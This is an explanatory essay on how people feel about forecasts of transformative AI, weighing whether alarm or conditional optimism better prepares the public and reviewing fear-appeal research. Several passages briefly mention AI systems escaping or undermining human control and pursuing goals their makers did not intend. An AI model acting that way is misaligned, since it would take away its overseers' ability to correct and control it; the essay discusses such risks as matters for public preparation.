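# Emotional responses to predictions of transformative AI, and whether optimism or alarm better prepares the public

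## What people are reacting to, and what being prepared would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that normally requires human thought, such as writing, programming or reading medical scans. Many researchers and several heads of AI companies expect it to become far more capable, and some of them say it could put large numbers of people out of work or even end human life. The public heard such warnings in 2023 and again, more bluntly, in September 2026. The warnings raise the question of how people, especially the young, respond emotionally to such predictions, and the policy question of whether alarming or hopeful messages leave a society better prepared.

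### Three terms

Many of the forecasts concern *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change economies and daily life about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave three descriptions, any one of which would be enough. AI would qualify if it could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology with that much historical impact. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human staff, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages, or if AI-based surveillance or weapons caused a change on the same scale. None of the three requires AI to be conscious or have emotions. The standard is much higher than in advertising, where a new phone may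 be called transformative. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, a definition Karnofsky took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Transformative AI could arrive without it, since a system that sped up research in a few important sciences might remake the economy and still fail at much else. Campaigners sometimes define superintelligence a little less strictly. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it. Hardin (2026) explains in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the institute means AI that outperforms all humans at most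 cognitive tasks.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, in which people survive but can never recover what they had. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research group at Oxford, advised saying "extinction risk" in some settings, because everyone understands those words and "existential risk" is jargon. The word "existential" can also mislead, because a client whose therapist describes "existential dread" may never have thought about human extinction. Therapists often use the phrase to mean a lost sense of control and meaning, as a psychologist explains in The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*.

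### Job loss, loss of control, extinction

Job loss is the prediction closest to daily life. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 expert contributors, found mixed early evidence. Studies of Denmark and the United States showed no visible effect on total employment, while other research found falling employment among younger American workers in occupations exposed to AI and slower junior hiring at exposed British firms. Some economists expect a hard adjustment followed by new work, as with earlier machines. Others argue that if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment could fall a long way and stay low.

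People who hear this prediction can picture it happening to them, and they picture losing more than a salary. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026), citing the Washington Post, quotes Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association as saying that people who lose a job may also lose their purpose, because they have tied so much of their identity to a career. For a student, the same prediction bears on this year's decision about what to study.

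Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require three things: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the opportunity, such as access to power grids or financial networks. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. People could also lose control passively, by handing over so many decisions to AI that they no longer direct what happens. A college student who spoke to CBS News for *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026) expressed a worry closer to this passive version when he described his anxiety about society's "concerning amount of reliance" on AI.

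People are also reacting to predictions of human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) contains a single-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, distinguishes endurable harms, which victims can recover from or find ways to live with, from terminal ones, which kill them or permanently cripple their prospects. Society can endure a wave of unemployment, but because extinction is terminal, every useful step has to come beforehand, and a person can take hardly any of those steps alone. That may be why this prediction so easily makes people feel that acting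 is futile. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, quoted in The Week, compares distress about AI with depression over climate change, in which people sense that something is deeply wrong and doubt that acting would help.

The predictions overlap. Loss of control might end in extinction or leave people alive but marginal, and mass unemployment could happen without either. Speakers often don't separate them. Hardin moves in one sentence from economic displacement through lost liberties and lost control to the possible end of the species, and a reader who feels uneasy afterwards could be uneasy about any of these. Infobae reports that Sha Sajadieh, who leads the AI Index at Stanford University, told the Washington Post that most distress about AI concerns more immediate things, so a headline that people fear AI is poor evidence that they fear extinction.

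### What people may be feeling

A university textbook chapter, *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, makes the usual distinction between fear and anxiety. Fear follows a specific event and comes with the thought that something bad is happening or is about to. Anxiety precedes the event, may have no clear trigger, and comes with a sense of having less control. By that standard, an employee opening a dismissal letter feels fear, and someone reading a forecast about 2035 feels anxiety. However, according to *Understanding the heterogeneity of anxiety using a translational neuroscience approach* (2024), it remains unclear whether the two differ reliably in experience, in the body or in the brain, and ordinary speakers use "anxiety", "fear" and "worry" inconsistently. So if someone tells an interviewer that AI "scares" her, the word alone is weak evidence of which emotion she feels.

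Worry consists mostly of thoughts. *Preoccupation as psychopathological process and symptom in adjustment disorder* gives a widespread definition of it as a chain of unpleasant, hard-to-control thoughts about possible threats. In the paper's example, a worrier who has lost a job thinks "What if I run out of money and lose my flat?", whereas the sober thought would be that there will be less money next month. *Worry about the Future in the Climate Change Emergency* reports that climate researchers regard worry as less overwhelming than anxiety, and that some of them have found productive forms of it. The two views probably differ partly because clinicians mostly see people whose worry has already got out of hand.

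*Anticipatory anxiety* is distress about something that has not yet happened. The medical database MedGen describes it as worry and low mood with bodily arousal, which can mean a racing heart or a tight chest. Therapists told CBS News that concern about AI is reasonable, but that it becomes a problem when the thoughts take up so much of the day that the person is no longer present with friends and family.

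Anger differs from these because an angry person holds somebody responsible. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, he accused developers of "gambling with our lives". A listener who believes him may feel more angry than afraid and want new rules more than comfort.

Excitement is pleasure at something good that one expects, and it demands no effort. Hope is easily confused with excitement but leaves room for doubt. *Parenting and Future Anxiety* summarises a psychological model in which people who picture a good future feel hope and then concentrate on the activities that would bring that future about. The model treats hope and anxiety as connected feelings of varying strength, so a person can feel a good deal of both.

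In 2026, 52% of American adults told the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that they felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Infobae. The question compares two attitudes, so the answers don't show how strong the concern is, how often it comes to mind or whether it disturbs sleep. Someone who is mildly uneasy and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who lies awake worrying about extinction. A survey by Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, used a different question, and about one American in four named AI as a source of anxiety, according to Boston 25 News' *Survey: 1 in 4 Americans Are Anxious About AI*. That figure doesn't measure illness either. Bindu Sivasankaran Nair, a consultant writing in the Hindustan Times in October 2026, notes that "AI anxiety" has no universally accepted definition. To measure distress, researchers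 would have to ask how frequent and intense it is, and how it affects sleep, concentration and work.

### Preparedness at three levels

*Preparedness* means steps, taken before an event, that reduce its harm. Individuals, institutions and governments can all take such steps, but usually different ones.

For an individual, being prepared means having skills, savings and ways of coping. Demand for freelance translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, according to research cited by Bengio and colleagues. A translator with six months' expenses saved and a second line of work would have been better off than one without. Learning new skills is less certain to help, because studies of retraining show mixed results. The therapists at CBS News suggest limiting how much one reads about AI and focusing on what one can control. Coping this way doesn't change the odds of the event itself, but it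 lowers distress and may keep a person fit to act.

Institutions can prepare in ways no individual can. A school can teach pupils how to recognise fabricated video. An employer can tell staff early which tasks it intends to automate, give them a say in how, and pay for retraining, which is roughly what Nair recommends. An emergency planner can make sure a hospital has offline backups and has rehearsed what to do if an AI-assisted cyberattack takes down its computers.

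Governments can require outside experts to test powerful systems before companies release them, pay unemployment insurance to people whose jobs disappear, and decide in advance who does what after a serious incident. Bengio and colleagues group such measures by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it, or adapt so that the next one does less damage. For unemployment, a government might watch for occupations at risk, support workers between jobs, fund reskilling after layoffs, and expand lifelong learning. A failure in one area can undermine preparation in another. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

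Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most of these measures work against harms from AI, so being prepared often means having done what seems sensible. They also warn that a government may lock in ineffective rules if it acts too early, or leave people exposed if it waits for firm proof.

The level that matters also depends on the prediction. Savings help with job loss but not extinction. Most people can help reduce the risk of extinction or loss of control only as citizens or at work, by voting, pressing for rules or choosing a job in AI safety. A study that counted only household precautions would therefore miss most of the relevant actions. But expressing support for regulation in a poll does not by itself make anyone safer.

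### Likelihood, tone and action

Debates about alarm and optimism tend to merge how likely people think a harm is, the tone they use to discuss it, and what they do about it. Karnofsky's 2016 essay shows how much these can differ, since it combines a modest estimate and a dry tone with a large commitment. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at no less than 10%, said he could not be certain, and on that basis planned to make the risks a major priority for his foundation.

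*Alarm*, in public communication, means stressing how severe, likely or near a danger is. An alarming message can be accurate or wildly wrong. *Denial* means saying or acting as if a risk will not occur, whatever the evidence. An engineer who has studied the arguments and concludes that extinction is very unlikely is not in denial if new evidence could change her mind. *Conditional optimism* is the view that a good outcome is achievable if people acknowledge a risk and act on it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, came close to this view when he said, according to CBS News, that the probability of something bad is very low if developers build AI the right way and very high if they build it the wrong way. His statement can reassure or frighten a listener, depending on which half she remembers.

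Bengio signed the extinction statement in 2023, and in his foreword to the 2026 review he wrote that working with its many experts had left him "hopeful". He gave no probability there, so his case shows only that a person can treat extinction as a global priority without despairing. The four invented people below illustrate a complete separation between the probability someone assigns and how they feel about it.

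| Person | Estimate of grave harm from AI | Tone | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | High | Hopeful | Campaigns for testing rules through her union |
| Student | High | Despairing | Stops studying and reads forecasts at night |
| Civil servant | Low | Calm | Writes an incident plan anyway |
| Investor | Will not consider it | Cheerful | Does nothing |

The nurse and the student agree about how likely the harm is, so a poll that asked only about that would group them together. One that asked only about mood might group the nurse with the investor. Neither poll would identify the civil servant, who expects no disaster but has done more than most people to limit one. If a campaign makes more people call AI dangerous, a poll that asks only about likelihood can't show whether they are responding like the nurse or like the student. The evidence needs to show which messages lead people to useful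 action, and how much distress those messages cause.

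## Does denying a risk hamper preparation? The arguments on both sides

People who warn the public about AI usually defend doing so by pointing to what silence would cost. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Many steps that reduce the harm of an event work only if somebody takes them before it happens.
2. People and governments prepare only for events that they think possible.
3. Some preparation for the effects of AI would be worth more than it costs.
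4. Therefore, pretending that a risk will not occur removes preparation that would have paid.

### Who makes the argument, and how well it holds

Dario Amodei has argued that playing down AI's threat to jobs leaves workers unprepared. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He said companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" this, because most workers had no idea it was coming. "The first step is warn," he said, and he thought workers would be slightly better off even if they got only the warning. He also suggested measures that would take much longer, such as having the government take perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of an AI model and redistribute it. If a legislature began debating such a tax only after the layoffs, the money would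 come too late for the first people to lose their jobs.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used a childhood memory to argue against denying the risks of AI. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled being afraid of shapes in his dark bedroom, then turning on the light and finding clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, the light is on and the creatures are real, and some people are spending enormous sums to convince everyone else that they are only clothes. "You are guaranteed to lose if you believe the creature isn't real," he said. That is too strong, since someone who ignores a danger may be lucky, and the story assumes that the danger exists, which his opponents dispute. Checking is sensible either way, though, and much of what Clark asked for amounts to that. He urged people to force AI companies to publish data on employment, users' mental health and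 systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the strongest version of the first premise in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone. On that view, nobody gets a second try, and the preparation that matters is an international halt before anyone builds it.

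Preparing for a risk in advance usually means acting on a warning that is still unclear. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to argue that policymakers who wait for certainty can face severe consequences. The same problem exists with AI, where the proof that a system can escape human control might be an actual escape.

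The second premise holds only if "possible" doesn't mean "likely", since people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. Some preparation also happens for unrelated reasons. A hospital that keeps offline backups to protect against ordinary criminals can also use them after an AI-assisted attack, even if its director thinks AI is a fad. Denial mostly prevents preparation that makes sense for one risk alone, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities before release.

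Believing in a risk does not guarantee that anyone prepares for it, either. Day and Dennis, in *How Firms Can Overcome the Paradox of Preparedness*, observe that organisations most likely do nothing when a credible warning leaves the timing and consequences uncertain, however loud the alarm. They point to how little was done after Bill Gates's 2015 talk on the world's unreadiness for a pandemic. Some kinds of preparation therefore require people to stop denying the risk, but that alone does not ensure any kind of preparation.

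### A worked example

The third premise depends on numbers, as an invented example can show. Suppose an event would cause a loss of $100 billion and its true probability is 10%. A government can do nothing, buy a modest programme that costs $2 billion and would cut the loss by 40%, or buy a heavy one that costs $20 billion and would cut it by 70%.

A programme's expected benefit is the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the event, which is 10% here. The modest programme would prevent a loss of 40, so its expected benefit is 4, and subtracting its cost of 2 leaves a net gain of 2. The heavy programme would prevent a loss of 70, so its expected benefit is 7, and subtracting its cost of 20 leaves a net loss of 13.

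| Believed probability | Apparent net gain, modest | Apparent net gain, heavy | Choice | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (denial) | −2 | −20 | Neither | 0 |
| 10% (accurate) | +2 | −13 | Modest | +2 |
| 90% (exaggerated) | +34 | +43 | Heavy | −13 |

A government in denial forgoes a gain of 2. One that believes the probability is 90% buys the heavy programme and loses 13, which leaves it 15 worse off than if it had known the truth. Exaggeration does far more damage than denial in this example, so the argument from denial supports accuracy and does not justify exaggeration.

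The probability estimate can be fairly rough. The modest programme is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, and the heavy one is better only above 60%, so any estimate between those figures leads to the right choice. An honest analyst who estimates 3% makes the same mistake as a government in denial, although new evidence could still change her mind.

With other numbers, denial becomes the worse error. If the true probability were 90%, denial would forgo a gain of 43. If it were still 10% but the loss were 1,000, the heavy programme would be the better choice and denial would forgo 50. People concerned with extinction reason this way from small probabilities. According to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton argues that even a relatively small chance of extinction deserves serious attention because extinction is irreversible.

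But no one knows the probability of extinction even roughly. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes societal collapse at 10–20%, but *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess". If the loss is large enough, almost any programme looks worthwhile at almost any probability, so the calculation no longer helps anyone choose between them. The calculation also assumes that the programmes work. At a probability of 10%, the modest programme has to cut the loss by more than 20% to be worth its price, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most measures against AI harms work.

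The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen would say that the table leaves out the largest loss, the delay to AI's benefits. In a 2023 essay for his firm a16z, he called AI quite possibly the best thing civilisation has created, and its development a moral obligation, "far from a risk that we should fear". If he is right about the benefits, delaying them would be a much larger loss than the money spent on the programme that caused the delay. That loss belongs in the calculation and could easily outweigh the case for a heavy programme, but it doesn't affect how likely the harm is. Andreessen goes from AI's value to the conclusion that there is nothing to fear, but a technology can be both enormously valuable and dangerous.

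The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with the warnings more carefully. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. Their view differs from denial because it rests on an account of how AI and society interact that events could prove wrong. They would reject the heavy programme but could still support the modest one. They use "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription. The prediction is the weakest of the three, because evidence that today's systems are tools doesn't show that later ones will be.

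### The case against alarm

Alarm could still do more harm than good, even if the risk is real. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies most of the chips used to train and run AI models, argued this throughout 2026, though his tone varied. In March he said, "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). By September he was saying there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 (Hong, *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons*, 2026).

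**False alarms reduce trust.** Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the "doomers" have a "horrible" track record. According to *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026), his example was Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which Huang said rested on a prediction that proved wrong. Amodei's jobs forecast may prove wrong too. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, had found no material rise in American unemployment caused by AI. People who remember such forecasts may ignore the next one. Policy Options noted that a mistaken emergency alert damaged the authorities' credibility, though it also saw a chance to get people to prepare while the shock was fresh.

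Amodei's range of one to five years runs until May 2030, so his forecast hasn't failed yet. A 10% risk should also fail to materialize nine times out of ten, so a warning about one isn't mistaken just because nothing happens. But a listener can't tell from a single case whether the forecaster was careful or wrong. Forecasters would keep more trust if they gave a probability and a date, and said what would change their minds. Amodei gave a date range, but he said "could" instead of giving a probability. Hinton's advice was worse because hospitals that followed it would have run short of doctors.

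**Dread paralyses people.** Clark told his audience about one of his wife's relatives, a schoolteacher, who had a nightmare about being stuck in traffic behind a car that wouldn't move. In the dream, the teacher honked and screamed, knowing it was a robot car and nothing could be done. Therapists told CBS News that people absorbed in catastrophic what-ifs lose touch with their values and what matters to them at that moment. Somebody in that state is unlikely to retrain or write to a legislator.

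Defenders of warnings answer that dread paralyses people when a warning gives them nothing to do. Amodei's warning came with a list of policies, and he said that although nobody can stop the train, people can "steer it 10 degrees in a different direction". This is a good reply about job loss but a weaker one about extinction, which a single reader can do very little to prevent. It would also take experiments to show whether a list of actions prevents paralysis. Distress is also a harm in itself, even for people who go on to act. If winning support for the modest programme caused distress equivalent to a loss of 3, the net gain of 2 would become a net loss of 1.

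**Doom talk is marketing.** To an investor, a product that might replace half of all junior office workers sounds worth owning. Amodei gave his interview about job losses after a day on stage promoting his company's newest models, and according to Axios he acknowledged the contradiction. Romero's (2025) reply to people who warn about the thing they are selling is "Then stop." A post on the forum LessWrong, *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals*, argues that the public hears about existential risk only from Anthropic and OpenAI, and so takes it for marketing. Huang also suspects "ulterior reasons" and says the companies are really asking for relief from laws that already apply to them.

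Amodei answers those who accuse him of hype by asking "what if they're right?" That's a fair question, because a bad motive doesn't make a statement false. The accusation also fits Hinton poorly, since he left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. Huang's motives are open to suspicion too. Hinton has suggested that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. According to Newsbeast's *Δεν είναι αλήθεια ότι η AI θα είναι το τέλος* (2026), Nvidia also opposes strict regulation while recommending that customers buy its new tool for confining AI agents that go astray.

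A speaker's motives matter when listeners cannot check a claim, which is a reason to let outsiders check it. The two camps are closer on this than they sound. Huang supports third-party safety auditors, and Clark wants companies to publish their data.

Romero's answer is a good test of whether a company means what it says, but it would do less to lower the risk, because an employer who wants to replace staff could buy the software from a competitor. In a letter, more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories said that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected this when Klein raised it, saying that nobody forces a laboratory to ship an untested product. He is right that a company can always refuse, but one company's refusal wouldn't necessarily stop the others.

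**Warnings speed up a race.** A government that hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude that it should build such AI first. President Trump, who dismissed the warnings, posted in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS". By contrast, Nvidia's Huang objects in TechRadar's *I don't like it when doomers are out scaring people* that alarm damages America's chances of leading. The same warning is unlikely to speed a country up and slow it down at once, though it might push Washington to build faster and make a town less willing to allow a data centre.

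Promises of great wealth encourage racing just as much as warnings do. A government that fully believed Andreessen's essay would have a strong reason to hurry and no reason for caution. How a government reacts to a warning probably depends on whether it pays more attention to the claim that AI is powerful or the claim that its makers may be unable to control it. Speakers who worry about a race would do well to stress the second claim.

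**Predictions can cause harm.** Huang's best argument is that warnings could cause a shortage of software engineers by frightening graduates away from the field when the country needs more engineers than ever (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). He added in September that such talk could scare young people away from college. The engineering prediction would then defeat itself, because a shortage is the opposite of what the alarmists forecast. Employers are more likely to make an alarming prediction come true. Axios described executives discussing whether to pause job listings until they knew if AI could do the work better. If enough of them pause listings, junior hiring will fall regardless of what the software can do.

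Reassurance can also mislead students, however. A student who trains for a job because someone told her it was safe loses just as many years if the job disappears. She needs a forecast for her own occupation, with its uncertainty made clear. Neither the warning about "half of all entry-level jobs" nor Huang's estimate that AI has created more than half a million jobs is such a forecast.

Huang has also argued that pessimism discourages investment in making AI safe (Çelebi, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams "doomsday" AI narratives*). But in October 2026, weeks after the loudest warnings so far, his own company pledged $250 million worth of time on advanced computers, over five years, to British research on AI safety (King, 2026, *Would halt chip supply to buyers who develop unsafe AI*). His argument would not lead one to expect this pledge, though a single donation proves little about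 investors in general.

### Why successful warnings look mistaken

The track record of past warnings, on which Huang relies, is harder to interpret than he suggests. When people heed a warning and prevent the disaster, the warning looks like an exaggeration. This is called the *preparedness paradox*, though Day and Dennis use nearly the same words for a different problem, the failure to act on a credible warning. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give him afterwards. His example is the captain of the Titanic, whom everyone blames for hitting the iceberg but few would have praised for steering round it.

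Tabarrok encountered the paradox when a critic of one of his papers cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as a predicted disaster that never came. It never came partly because of the Montreal Protocol, a treaty under which governments cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals. A commenter on *The hidden asymmetry in personal preparedness*, another LessWrong post, similarly says that the year-2000 computer problem was real and that people fixed it.

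The paradox also appears in the worked example. If the government buys the modest programme, then nine times out of ten no disaster comes, and voters see 2 spent for nothing. In the remaining case they see a disaster that cost 60 despite the programme, and have to imagine the further 40 it prevented. Politicians respond to the fact that nobody observes the benefit, and Tabarrok concludes that they are "paid to deal with emergencies not to avoid them". He cites the British inquiry into COVID-19, which found that planners had concentrated on coping with a disease's effects rather than preventing its spread.

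The paradox is also a tempting excuse, because anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can claim to have prevented it. The claim is credible for ozone because a treaty reduced the known cause. Amodei could make it about his jobs forecast only if he could name the programme that saved the jobs. When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have worked, it may have been mistaken, or the risk may have been real but not come about. Telling these apart requires examining what people did in the meantime.

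A failure to prepare is even harder to learn from when the risk is extinction. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* imagines two civilisations, one that looks for asteroids and deflects them and one that does nothing. As long as no asteroid hits, both judge their strategy a success. If one hits the second civilisation, nobody there survives to revise that judgment, so neglecting an extinction risk always looks successful to those able to assess it. This reasoning applies to any extinction risk, however far-fetched, so it gives no reason to believe in a particular one. But it does mean that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

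### Optimism that depends on action

Some optimists accept that the risk is real, and their optimism is conditional. In the speech about the creature in the dark, Clark called himself an optimist both about how fast the technology will develop and about people's ability to make it work for them. He then said that success wasn't certain and that he was "deeply afraid". Amodei takes a similar line in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as its subtitle, *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, shows. In the worked example, the conditional optimist accepts the 10% and pays for the modest programme, and the denier does neither.

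Sam Altman bases his optimism on history. He has written that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. That is probably true and compatible with job losses, but it doesn't show how the lamplighter could pay the rent in the year that electric light arrives. History also provides little evidence about the risk of extinction, because humanity survived every past technology that historians can study.

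Huang is hard to classify because only some of his optimism is conditional. In Berlin in October 2026, he called for "responsible optimism" and said that leaders should describe a future of optimism instead of fear. He told Klein that if laboratories cannot contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", and he told Bloomberg that he would stop supplying chips to a customer who was developing unsafe AI, after talking to them. But in Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*, he says without conditions that AI is "completely in our control" and that the chance of the world ending by 2030 is zero.

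An estimate of exactly zero, unlike a very low one, can never rise with new evidence, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the starting figure. Huang may have meant only that the chance was tiny, as people speaking on television often do. Taken literally, his figure fits the definition of denial for that one prediction, though he clearly believes in smaller dangers and spends money on them. His case also weakens the second premise a little, because the containment and monitoring he recommends against everyday accidents might also help against a larger loss of control, whether or not he thinks one is possible. But he wants companies to answer to existing laws before legislators write new ones for AI, and a public that shared his certainty would have little reason to ask for rules aimed at superintelligence.

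Conditional optimism can also fail to help the public prepare. Amodei is confident in AI if developers build it "in the right way," but his confidence helps a society prepare only if someone spells out what the right way requires and checks whether the companies, including his own, are following it.

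## How fear and hope change behaviour: the psychological models and their tests

People who defend warnings about AI say that dread stops readers from acting only when a warning gives them nothing to do. Psychologists have tested a general version of this claim since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, cancer and sexually transmitted disease. A *fear appeal* is a message that describes a threat to change what people do. *Efficacy* is the belief that a protective action works (*response efficacy*) and that one can carry it out (*self-efficacy*).

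### From threat to action, or to avoidance

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the *extended parallel process model* in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, to explain why some frightening messages persuade people and others fail. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes what happens when someone meets a warning:

1. She judges the threat, meaning how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to her. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, she does nothing.
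2. If the threat seems serious, she judges whether the recommended action works and whether she could do it.
3. If her sense of efficacy outweighs the threat, she tries to control the danger. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen takes sunscreen to the beach.
4. If the threat outweighs her sense of efficacy, she tries to control her fear instead. She avoids the subject, plays down the risk or decides that the speaker is manipulating her.

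The size of the threat therefore determines how strongly a person reacts, and efficacy determines whether she acts or avoids. The change from action to avoidance can be abrupt. A person with moderate faith in the action tries harder as the threat grows, until the threat seems insurmountable and she gives up. Witte calls this the critical point. If Witte is right, a campaigner whose frightening leaflet worked can't assume that a more frightening one would work better.

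Radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, illustrates a failure at the first step. In 1988 American authorities urged the occupants of 80 million homes to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they thought their own levels were below average. Witte puts nuclear accidents and radioactive waste at the other extreme, since people dread them and don't know what they can do about them. After the Chernobyl disaster, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own countries' reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear plants, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% asked about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity.

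The model is easy to apply to AI. Suppose a newspaper prints this invented warning:

> AI systems may soon run the software behind hospitals, banks and power stations. Some of their developers say that these systems could escape human control within ten years and that nobody would be safe if they did.

A reader who believes it accepts that the harm would be severe and would include her. The warning contains no action, so according to Witte she falls back on what she already thinks about her own influence. If she thinks she has none, she will probably turn the page or call it hype. Now suppose the newspaper adds three sentences:

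> Parliament votes next month on whether outside experts must test these systems before release. Your representative is undecided. Write to her this week at the address below.

Almost anyone can write a letter, so self-efficacy is high. Response efficacy is much weaker, because one letter may not change a vote and the law may not prevent a disaster. If letters did change votes on an earlier bill, the newspaper could strengthen response efficacy by reporting that.

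### What the experiments on fear found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. The largest one on fear appeals, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. In each study, one group saw a frightening message and another saw a milder message, a neutral one or none. The usual measure is the *effect size* (d), the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. The average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour together was d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). This modest shift puts the typical person who saw the frightening message near the 61st percentile of the comparison group. The average combines changes in opinion, such as thinking worse of smoking, with changes in behaviour, such as quitting.

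Three other reviews looked more closely at efficacy. In *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen tested Witte's model and concluded that strong fear appeals changed behaviour most when efficacy was high and produced the most defensive reactions when it was low. In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), Bigsby and Albarracín pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and left out attitudes.

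| Review | Outcome | Results (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Behaviour | 0.26 for statements that the action works; 0.25 for statements that people can do it |
| Peters and colleagues | Behaviour | Effect of threat when efficacy is high: 0.31. Effect of efficacy when threat is high: 0.71 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 0.43 with an efficacy statement; 0.21 without |
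| Bigsby and Albarracín | Intentions, behaviour | 0.35 with a statement that the action works; 0.18 without |

All four found that fear appeals work better when people have reason to believe in the recommended action. Bigsby and Albarracín also examined 19 comparisons in which researchers had added efficacy information to a highly frightening message. The average effect was d = 0.79, far more than the 0.31 for fear appeals overall. But some of the comparison messages told people that the action was useless or difficult, which increases the measured effect.

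Their most surprising result was that it helped to tell people that an action works, but telling them that they could do it (self-efficacy information) made no measurable difference. This is tentative because only one of the 84 papers they used varied self-efficacy information on its own. If it also holds for AI, campaigners would gain little by offering an easy action, such as signing a petition, to people who think petitions achieve nothing.

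Making a message more frightening may not help much either. In the 21 samples where Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare high with moderate fear, the difference was close to zero (d = −0.05). They found no sign of the critical point, but the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so they could have missed a real one. Fear appeals were about twice as effective for one-time actions, such as getting a vaccination (0.43), as for repeated ones, such as exercise (0.21). If the same holds for AI, fear appeals should be better at getting someone to write one letter than at keeping them politically active for years.

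### Does fear backfire without a workable action?

The reviewers draw opposite practical conclusions. Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, whereas Peters and colleagues advise using threatening messages only when pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. Practitioners are also divided. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favour fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

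Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement. But a smoker who reads a frightening leaflet without advice already knows that quitting would help, so many people in their "no statement" studies probably had high efficacy. Peters and colleagues used only experiments that deliberately raised or lowered efficacy. In those six experiments, threat made behaviour worse when efficacy was low, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance and, with so few studies, could easily be due to chance.

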